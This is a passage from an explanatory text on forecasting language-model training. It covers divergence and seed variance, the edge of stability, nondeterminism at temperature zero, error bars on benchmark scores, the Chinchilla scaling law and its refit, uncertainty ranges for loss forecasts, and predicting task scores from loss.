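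Larger models diverged more often at the same level of noise, mainly because they were deeper. Widening a ten-layer model had little effect. With only 5% noise, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38% for the true rate.

None of the 20 runs on clean data diverged. If the true divergence rate were 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs. These results therefore give little assurance to a company planning one very expensive run, especially if the 20 runs used a smaller model.

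When some runs fail, the average loss across all runs describes neither the failures nor the successes. It is better to report the share of runs that diverged and the spread of losses among the rest. Large attention logits, the scores that determine how much weight each token gives to earlier ones, may provide an early warning of failure. Zhang and colleagues found that, with noisy data, settings in which the largest logit exceeded about 1,800 by step 1,000 had at least one failure among 20 seeds. With clean data and an excessive learning rate, the threshold was about 4,000. Some runs in these settings still succeeded, so the thresholds are better at identifying risky settings than at predicting whether a particular run will fail.

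### The edge of stability

Exact training paths are hard to predict partly because gradient descent often runs close to the point where it should become unstable. As in the kernel limit, that point depends on the learning rate η and the curvature. For a loss of ½Sx², where the sharpness S measures how strongly the loss curves, the critical sharpness is 2/η, or 200 if η is 0.01. At a sharpness of 190, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS = −0.9, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks towards zero. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the swings are 117 times as large.

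In ordinary networks, unlike in the kernel limit, the curvature changes during training. Researchers reported in 2021 that the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction, tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) explain why training doesn't diverge. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights start to swing across a steep valley. The gradients on the two sides don't cancel exactly, and the remainder pushes the weights towards flatter ground with a force proportional to the square of the swing. The sharpness then falls below the threshold, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again. When several directions reach the threshold together,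 the swings interact and the exact path is often chaotic.

The average path is easier to describe. With one unstable direction, Cohen and colleagues model it as

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here w stands for the average weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, ∇S for the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² for the average squared size of the swings. Since the sharpness stays near 2/η, its average rate of change must be zero. Only one value of σ² achieves this:

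σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|²

If ∇S · ∇L = −8 and |∇S|² = 400, then σ² is 0.04 and a typical swing is 0.2. The sign of each swing doesn't affect the average path.

In experiments on several types of network, this "central flow" stayed close to the real path over long periods, while ordinary gradient flow, which ignores the swings, drifted away. However, the derivation is informal, and the tests used the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models train on small batches. Calculating the flow also requires the gradients of the loss and the sharpness all along the path, so it is more useful for explaining a training run than for avoiding the need to do one.

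The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, but in real training the sharpness first overshoots this value and then settles. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the swings and reproduces the overshoot, though not perfectly. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the approach to Adam, for which it describes existing theory as underdeveloped. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) compares three of these descriptions.

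Until recently, it was unclear whether language models train at the edge of stability. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked more than 3,000 points in over 100 pretraining runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. At each point they replaced the true loss with a simple curved approximation and simulated training on it at different learning rates. In one example the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but exploded at 1.2 times that rate, so the run was close to the edge.

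Most runs spent long periods at the edge, but not with small batches or after a large enough cut in the learning rate. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that sensitivity closely follows the learning rate, although neither group tested whether the edge causes that sensitivity. Cai and colleagues also found that the loss always curved slightly downwards in some directions. In the simple approximation, training diverges along these directions at any learning rate, but the real runs remained stable. A forecast based only on local curvature can therefore fail even well below the edge.

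### Different text from the same prompt

A finished model can also give different results from one run to the next. The software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but it often doesn't.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 equals 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) equals 1,010. A model performs a great many additions for every token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher.

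*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that when a model generates text, the order of addition usually changes because the batch size changes. Servers process several users' requests together, and the order depends on how many are in the batch, so a user's answer can change because the server is busier. People often blame the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, but repeating exactly the same batch gives exactly the same numbers.

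Thinking Machines Lab asked a large language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of two versions of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that this fix doesn't guarantee the same text on different types of GPU, and presents a stricter method that does.

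These differences can affect benchmark scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. That is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems, but it could easily make a rival model seem better or worse. On a test of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations fell to zero on the competition and 0.12 points on the larger test. Yuan and colleagues recommend using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero, or reporting several randomly sampled runs with error bars.

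Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how such differences develop as a reasoning model writes. They slightly changed the numbers representing the prompt, generated text at temperature zero, and compared the model's internal values for each pair of texts. In about 90% of pairs, the model chose the same tokens at first, and the internal values sometimes moved closer together. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

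Jaca and colleagues see this as a sign of chaos. The evidence for great sensitivity is good, but the distance between texts grew in jumps, and exponential curves generally fitted it poorly. If the growth were steadily exponential, a forecaster could use the size of the initial error to calculate how long a prediction would last. Since it wasn't, a more useful measure is the number of tokens before the first difference, which Jaca and colleagues also recorded. They followed the texts of only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so this number may typically be quite different in larger models.

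### Error bars for a benchmark score

Even a model that always gave the same answers would have an uncertain score, because its benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 56% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 63%. On a test with two options per question, the score is therefore compatible with guessing. If the questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage, the uncertainty is larger.

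A claim about a training method also has to allow for the seed. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores of models with different seeds, and k the number of seeds. A slightly cautious estimate of the standard error of their average score is

√(p(1 − p)/n + s²/k)

It is cautious because some of the randomness on individual questions enters both terms. If s is 2 points and the average score is 56%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

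| Seeds | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

With 200 questions, training 19 more models barely helps, and writing more questions would be much cheaper. With 2,000 questions, the seeds matter more. The formula can leave out the seed term if the claim is only about one finished model, or the question term if the claim is only about these particular questions.

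When two models answer the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 56% on 200 questions, with 18 that only A gets right and 10 that only B gets right. The standard error of the difference is then 2.6 points. It would be 4.9 points if each model had answered a separate set of questions, and it is smaller here because both models get many of the same questions right or wrong. A's 4-point lead is still only 1.5 standard errors. The models also differ on 28 questions, as many as changed in the PIQA experiment after a disturbance of 10⁻⁵. A's lead is therefore weak evidence that its training method is better.

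To test that claim, an engineer can train several models with each method and compare the averages. Suppose the engineer uses the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the scores follow a bell curve and s is 2 points, the engineer needs 6 seeds per method to detect a difference of 4 points, 17 for 2 points, and 64 for 1 point. These figures apply to a fixed set of questions.

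A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the scatter. With five seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With 20 seeds, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 1.5 times.

Nobody is likely to repeat the largest training runs 20 times, so forecasters have to estimate their scatter from smaller models. This is risky, since Zhang and colleagues found that some problems become more common as models get deeper. It helps to repeat runs at several sizes and check whether the scatter grows with size. If it does, the range for the large run should be wider than the range measured on the small models.

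## Forecasting the loss of a larger training run, with a range

Engineers fit a formula to the losses of many small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a large one. A range around that prediction has to allow for the scatter between repeated runs, for errors in the fitted constants and for the chance that the formula has the wrong form.

### The formula and the procedure

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the most widely used formula, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they trained:

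L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants that engineers estimate from the small runs.

E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. One later estimate of E is 1.82, so even an ideal model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 16%. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited amount of text. Together, these two terms make up the excess loss, and they shrink slowly. If α is 0.348, halving A/N^α takes 2^(1/0.348), or about 7.3, times as many parameters.

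A forecast takes five steps:

1. Fix the recipe: the architecture, the data mixture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the optimizer, and the rules that set the learning rate and batch size at each scale.
2. Train a ladder of small models with different values of N and D.
3. Fit the five constants to their final losses, leaving out the largest runs.
4. Predict the losses of those largest runs and compare the predictions with the results.
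5. If the errors are acceptable, refit the formula to all the runs, extrapolate to the planned run and record the forecast before the result is known.

The learning rate may differ between models, but the rule that sets it must stay the same. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the fitted constants depend on every choice in the recipe. Constants from one company's ladder are therefore a poor basis for forecasting another company's run.

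The ladder has to vary N and D separately. If every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, A/N^α and B/D^β would fall at nearly the same rate, and it would be hard to estimate them separately. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models. In one set of experiments, they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of several sizes at each. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 to compute the output and 4 to compute the gradient, so the training compute C is roughly 6ND, and a larger model gets fewer tokens at a fixed C.

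The fit compares the logarithm of each predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed one. Hoffmann and colleagues penalised the difference with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to larger ones. They set the boundary between small and larger errors at about 0.1%. An error of 1% then counts about a fifth as much as it would under a purely squared penalty, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. The search for the best constants can get stuck in a poor solution. The usual remedy is to start it from many points and keep the best result, and Hoffmann and colleagues used 4,500 starting points.

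Bryant and Liu tested the formula on five published collections of language-model runs, holding out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute. Its typical error was about 2% in two collections, 4% in another and nearly 10% in the other two. One of the collections with large errors consists mainly of models trained repeatedly on the same text, which the formula doesn't cover. Bryant and Liu's own formula has eight constants and separates the number of distinct training tokens from the total number, including repeats. Its typical errors on the same tests ranged from 0.5% to 6%.

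### How Kaplan and Hoffmann reached different advice

The formula can also show how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted power laws without a floor. They found that doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5% when data was plentiful. They acknowledged that the loss must eventually level off, but saw no sign of this in their largest models.

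Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most additional compute on larger models. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a 100-fold increase in compute should be used to train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute.

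Hoffmann and colleagues gave two main reasons for the disagreement. One was the learning-rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and much of the improvement comes near the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of how much data they wanted to study. The loss after 30 billion tokens is higher in a run scheduled for 130 billion than in one scheduled for 30 billion, so losses read from the middle of a run make training on less data look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this error contributed to the advice to favour larger models.

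The other reason was that Kaplan and colleagues used smaller models. Many of theirs had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' had more than 500 million. The curve relating compute to the best achievable loss bends slightly, so a straight line fitted to small models has the wrong slope at larger scales. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) cites later research that traced discrepancies between scaling laws to other details, including how researchers counted operations, how long the learning rate took to rise at the start of training, and whether they retuned other settings at each scale.

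Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. This was good evidence that Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, but a comparison of two models can't precisely determine the best ratio of parameters to tokens.

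### The refit and what it changes

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways. Two involved finding the best model at each compute budget and gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The third, fitting the full formula, gave a much higher ratio. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original data were not public, so they recovered 245 runs from a published figure, reading the model size and compute from each point's position and the loss from its colour. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and refitted the formula to the other 240.

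They found two problems with the original constants. The published values were rounded, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates B/D^β by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original code also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search stopped before it had found the best constants. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

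The table shows the effect on a forecast for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It uses the rounded constants from the original paper, the more precise ones that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source files, and the constants from their refit.

| | Original, rounded | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
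| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The refitted B is five times as large as the original, but the forecasts based on the unrounded constants and on the refit differ by less than 3%. The larger β offsets most of the increase in B, and the higher floor makes up for the smaller data term. Very different constants can describe almost the same curve within the range of the data, but the curves diverge outside it. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the unrounded original constants give 1.795 and the refit gives 1.878. The lower figure is below the refitted floor, so according to the refit no model trained with this recipe could reach it.

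The difference matters more for dividing the budget. When compute is fixed, a 1% larger model has to train on about 1% less data. The best split is the point at which the gain from one exactly balances the loss from the other:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla, the refit gives 0.028 on both sides, so the model was almost exactly the best size. The unrounded original constants give 0.029 on the left and 0.041 on the right, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. For Gopher's compute budget, the best size is 40 billion parameters under the original constants and 72 billion under the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter and their own fit about 20, in line with the other two methods.

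*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why people can state the advice as a single ratio. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at any compute budget. A ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α is 0.35. In the refit, the exponents are close but not equal, so the best ratio changes slowly with compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues also disputed the stated precision. The best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. The refit gave 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so its 80% confidence interval is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the original. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the original precision would have required about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000.

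The same early stopping explains the narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues used a bootstrap, which refits the formula to many random samples of the runs and measures how much the constants vary. Each refit's search for the best constants stopped soon after it started, so the constants hardly varied. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the figure again and found an interval about 0.045 wide, close to Besiroglu and colleagues' result. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the same finished solution instead of searching from scratch. A suspiciously narrow bootstrap interval is therefore a reason to check whether the refits converged.

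### Forecasts made in advance

A forecast recorded before a run finishes is a harder test of a formula than a fit to completed runs. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives an early example. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with the same method but with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, OpenAI used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. The result was close to the predicted curve. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

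Marin, a project that publishes its models, data and code, provides a more open example. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one model in Marin's 2026 Delphi series, Marin published a forecast of the final loss of the series' largest run before that run had finished. The run used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

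Most of the loss is a floor that no amount of training can remove, so an error of 0.2% in the total loss is a larger percentage of the excess above that floor. In the refitted forecast of 1.974 for Chinchilla, 0.2% of the loss is 0.004, or 2.5% of the excess. A forecast this close would still be useful, because on the refitted curve, raising compute 300-fold to Chinchilla's level lowers the loss from about 2.25 to 1.97, and an error of 0.004 is under 2% of that predicted improvement.

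Both examples are single successes by teams that controlled the whole training recipe, and companies may be less keen to publish forecasts that failed. The examples show that accurate forecasts for much larger runs are possible, but not how often such forecasts succeed. To measure that, a forecaster needs to give a range with each forecast and record how often the actual loss falls inside it.

### Putting a range around the forecast

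The quickest method propagates the uncertainty in the fitted constants. A fitting program can estimate how uncertain each constant is and how their errors are related. The forecaster then calculates how much the prediction would change if each constant moved slightly. With σ for the standard error of the prediction, J for the list of those rates of change and Cov for the table of variances and covariances,

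σ² = Jᵀ Cov J

σ depends strongly on how the errors in the fitted parameters are correlated. Suppose that shifting either the floor or the exponent by one standard error would change the forecast by 0.03. If the errors were independent, σ would be 0.042. But a fit that puts the floor too high usually also makes the curve approach it too steeply, so the errors partly cancel in the extrapolation. With a correlation of −0.95 between their effects on the forecast, σ would be only 0.009.

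Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used this method for models that link images with text, but forecast image-recognition accuracy rather than loss. For one large model, they predicted 79.6%, with a 95% interval of 78.8% to 80.4%, and an earlier project had measured 79.2%. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the comparison is imperfect because the earlier project showed the model each image about nine times, while the forecast assumed little or no repetition.

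The method treats the forecast as a straight-line function of small changes in the constants. This can fail for scaling laws because the constants that fit well can form a long, curved region, as Mlodozeniec and Frei found. A bootstrap avoids this straight-line approximation. The forecaster resamples the runs in the ladder with replacement, refits the formula and makes a forecast. After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, the middle 90% of the forecasts gives a 90% interval for the curve.

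This interval is too narrow for a new run, even when every refit converges, because it is a confidence interval for the curve. A prediction interval would also include the scatter between single runs. Suppose the curve's standard error at the target size is 0.006 and the standard deviation between repeated runs is 0.010. The 95% range is ± 0.012 for the curve but ± 1.96 × √(0.006² + 0.010²) = ± 0.023 for a new run, and the narrower range would contain the new run only about 69% of the time. Using four times as many small models would halve the range for the curve but leave the scatter unchanged, so the curve's range would contain a new run only about 43% of the time.

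Adding that scatter still doesn't cover the possibility that the formula is wrong. If the true curve levels off sooner than the formula allows, all the bootstrap forecasts will be too low, and they may agree closely with each other. Bryant and Liu therefore recommend conformal prediction, which builds ranges from the errors of earlier forecasts. Their procedure is:

1. Sort the runs along the direction of extrapolation, such as compute.
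2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40% and predict the losses of all the runs above that point.
3. Record the logarithm of each predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss.
4. Move the dividing point up by 5% of the runs and repeat, stopping when it passes 85%.
5. Use the extremes of the recorded errors to set the range for the new forecast.

Suppose this gives 39 errors and the forecaster wants a 90% range. Under the rule, the forecaster uses the second smallest and second largest errors. If these are −0.005 and 0.015, past forecasts have tended to be too high. The range around a forecast of 1.974 then runs from 1.974 × e^(−0.015) = 1.945 to 1.974 × e^(0.005) = 1.984. It extends further below the forecast than above it, which corrects for that tendency. With fewer than 19 errors, the rule can't give a finite 90% range.

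These errors include the scatter of single runs and any consistent fault in the formula. For example, Bryant and Liu fitted several formulas to 400 runs, then predicted the losses of seven larger runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest of the 400. The Chinchilla formula consistently overestimated the losses, and its conformal range was wider than those of two more flexible formulas that predicted better.

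Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that the new error is of the same kind as the recorded ones, which may not hold for a much larger run. If the dividing points only test forecasts over a tenfold increase in compute, the range is weak evidence about the error over a thousandfold increase. The procedure also predicts many of the same runs repeatedly, so 39 errors may contain much less information than 39 independent ones. Still, errors from real extrapolations seem a better basis for a range than a bootstrap alone. A forecaster can plot these errors against how far each forecast extrapolated, and widen the range if they grow with distance.

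### Distance and the unknown floor

The growth in forecast error is easiest to calculate for the exponent. Suppose the excess loss is proportional to C^(−α) and its value at the largest run in the ladder is known, but the estimate of α is off by 0.01. After a thousandfold rise in compute, the forecast of the excess is off by a factor of 1,000^0.01, or about 7%. The error is 2% after a tenfold rise and 15% after a millionfold rise. For Chinchilla, a 7% error in the excess would change the total loss by about 0.011, or 0.6%.

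That calculation assumes the floor is known, but in practice it never is. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that the uncertainty band widens with distance even when the floor is fixed, and add that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty tied to the other constants. This is because small runs are far above the floor, so a lower floor with a slower decline can fit them almost as well as a higher floor with a faster decline.

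The table compares two such curves, 1.8 + C^(−0.2) and 1.7 + 1.0956 × C^(−0.1731), where C is compute relative to the smallest run.

| Compute | Loss with floor 1.8 | Loss with floor 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.800 | 2.796 |
| 10 | 2.431 | 2.435 |
| 100 | 2.198 | 2.194 |
| 100,000 | 1.900 | 1.849 |

The curves differ by less than 0.005 on the three small runs, which ordinary variation between seeds could easily hide. They differ by 0.05 at a thousand times the largest run's compute. The difference looks more serious when measured in compute. The curve with the higher floor predicts that reaching a loss of 1.9 takes 100,000 units, while the other predicts about 18,500.

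Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the same ambiguity in four real ladders, including Marin's. For each ladder, they took the fit produced by the standard procedure and searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. From these they picked the fits with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest run's compute. The two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

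Part of this disagreement comes from an imperfect search for the best fit. The standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value, so other fits could match it. But a better search doesn't always remove the disagreement. On an artificial ladder, two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed 75-fold in the compute they implied.

To find the full range, Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the possible constants into boxes. For each box, they calculate the smallest fitting error any constants inside it could give. If that error exceeds the lowest found so far by more than a chosen tolerance, they discard the box. Otherwise they split it and repeat. This gives guaranteed limits on the forecasts of all the nearly best fits. With three constants, each limit took under a minute to find. With five constants and a strict tolerance, the method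 required too much computation, so the factors for the real ladders come from an ordinary search and may be too small.

A 14-fold disagreement about compute can mean only a small disagreement about loss, because the curve is flat. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, using 14 times as much compute as Chinchilla lowers the predicted loss by only 3%, and using 146 times as much lowers it by 5%. Marin's accurate forecast is therefore compatible with a wide set of equally good fits, since the fit it used may have been near the middle. The set has no stated probability and leaves out the scatter between runs, so it is not a prediction interval.

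### How forecasts go wrong

Mixing finished and unfinished runs still distorts fits in the way Hoffmann and colleagues described. Training one short model with its own complete learning-rate schedule checks for this directly. Bryant and Liu used a design that needs less compute for most of their own experiments. They kept the learning rate constant for most of a long run, started short branches at several points, and lowered the rate along each branch. This gave them losses from several properly finished runs for each long run.

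A trend in the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted losses, is a more general warning. Zhao and Ren recommend checking for one before using the fit to commit a larger budget, since it can reveal a changing slope or floor. Suppose the observed losses of three held-out runs, from smallest to largest, are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6% above the forecast. The average error is small, but the loss is falling more slowly than the formula predicts, and the error at the target size will probably be larger still. Errors that all have the same sign are also suspicious. If each error were equally likely to be positive or negative, six errors would all have the same sign about 3% of the time.

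The formula sometimes fits runs at the edge of the ladder badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five such runs, all large models trained on very little text. Hoffmann and colleagues' smallest compute budgets also had larger residuals than the others. Forecasters can refit the formula without the smallest or most unusual runs and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the range should include both predictions. Refitting cannot reveal a change of regime that begins beyond the largest run.

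The data can also change, because a large run may need more text than the source used for the ladder can supply. The company then adds other sources or repeats the same text. Zhao and Ren note that a new data distribution can alter both the floor and the slope. Repetition causes a separate problem. A large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can start to memorise it and do worse on new text, but the Chinchilla formula always gives a larger model a lower loss.

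Choosing a dataset from small runs carries the same risk. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained image models on random subsets of seven collections and measured their classification accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, training on half the images beat training on all of them by 0.9 percentage points when the model saw 20 million images in total, counting repeats. At 100 million, the half-size set was 4.7 points worse. On a collection of video frames, the full set was best at 50 million, but a subset of about 6% was best at 100 million. These are accuracies rather than losses, but they show that the best dataset for a short run may not be the best for a longer one.

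New training methods cause a similar difficulty when their benefit depends on scale. Nezhurina and colleagues compared CLIP, which trains a model to match images to captions, with MaMMUT, which also trains it to write captions. MaMMUT had higher error rates than CLIP in small runs but lower error rates in large ones. The switch came between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP on all three training datasets they tried. A company that tested both methods only below that range would have picked CLIP, the worse method for a large run.

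Suppose an old method's excess loss is C^(−0.10) and a new method's is 1.1 × C^(−0.12), with C again measured relative to the smallest run. The new method's excess loss is 10% higher at the smallest run, equal to the old method's at about 117 times the compute, and 8.5% lower at 10,000 times. An engineer who assumed that the difference measured at one size held at every size would mispredict the large run. If the ratio between the two excess losses drifts steadily as compute grows, each method needs its own fit and its own range. If those ranges overlap at the target size, the small runs are not enough to tell which method is better there.

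## From loss to performance on tasks

A company that has forecast its next model's loss to within 1% still doesn't know whether the model will be able to debug a program or pass a chemistry exam. Forecasters can predict a task score from training compute in two ways. They can forecast the loss and then convert it into a score (the two-step method), or fit a formula that relates compute directly to the score (the direct method). Both methods work only if scores change in a regular way as models grow, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

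### The two routes

To convert loss into a score, forecasters commonly use a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts at the level of guessing and flattens out at a ceiling:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from b to the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and the ceiling, and k is the steepness. On a test with four options per question, b is 25%. If a is 70 points, L₀ is 2.00 and k is 10, the loss of 1.974 forecast for Chinchilla in the previous section gives a score of 64.5%. The conformal range around that forecast, from 1.945 to 1.984, gives scores from 63% to 69%.

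The second step adds errors of its own, because the curve is only an estimate and the test has a limited number of questions. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

σ² = (slope × σ_loss)² + σ_curve² + σ_test²

Near a loss of 1.974, a change of 0.01 in the loss moves the score by 1.7 points. If the standard errors are 0.01 for the loss forecast, 2 points for the curve that converts loss to score, and 1 point for the test, the combined standard error is 2.8 points and the 95% range is ± 5.5 points. A forecaster who allowed only for the error in the loss would give ± 3.4 points. The combined figure assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, since a change in the training data can upset both the loss forecast and the curve.

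Performance on a task is hardest to forecast when all the small models still score near chance. If L₀ were 1.90 instead of 2.00, a model with a loss of 2.4 would score 25.5% instead of 26.3%. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 1 point, which is too large to tell the two curves apart. But at a loss of 1.974, the predicted score is 48% if L₀ is 1.90 and 64.5% if it is 2.00.

A partial remedy is to replace the general loss with a proxy closer to the task, such as the loss on the correct answers to the test questions. This loss often falls while the model still scores no better than guessing. In 2024 researchers used it to forecast scores on eight benchmarks for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 points on four benchmarks. The average error on the other four was 6.9 points, but scores on those also fluctuated between neighbouring saved copies of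 the same model, so some of the error was probably noise in the measured scores.

The direct route has fewer places to go wrong. In December 2025 researchers reported that a power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed:

−ln(score) = A/C^α

For example, if a model scores 40% and another with ten times the compute scores 55%, the formula gives 68% after the next tenfold increase and 78% after the one after that. A straight line through the raw scores would give 70% and 85%, then 100% after one more tenfold increase. The researchers tested the approach on models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and it extrapolated better than the two-step route, which they consider prone to compounding errors. They also proposed versions for other ratios of tokens to parameters and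 for several attempts at each question.

A test on which guessing earns 25% needs an adjustment, because the score of a very small model levels off at 25% instead of falling towards zero. A more serious problem with predicting scores directly from compute is that compute measures only how much training a model had, and a better recipe can get more out of the same amount. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, point out that models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform about equally well on tasks, even if they differ in size or in the number of training tokens, which is the main argument for predicting the loss first and then predicting task performance from it.

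Forecasters face the same choice with agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. Some predicted agents' scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human judgements.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

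In 2022 Jason Wei and coauthors described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks, models below a certain size did about as well as chance, and larger ones suddenly did much better. Forecasters cannot predict such a jump from the scores of small models, because those scores contain no trend to extrapolate.

Rylan Schaeffer and coauthors replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from the metric. Many tests give credit only for an answer that is right in full. If an answer has 10 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰:

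| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

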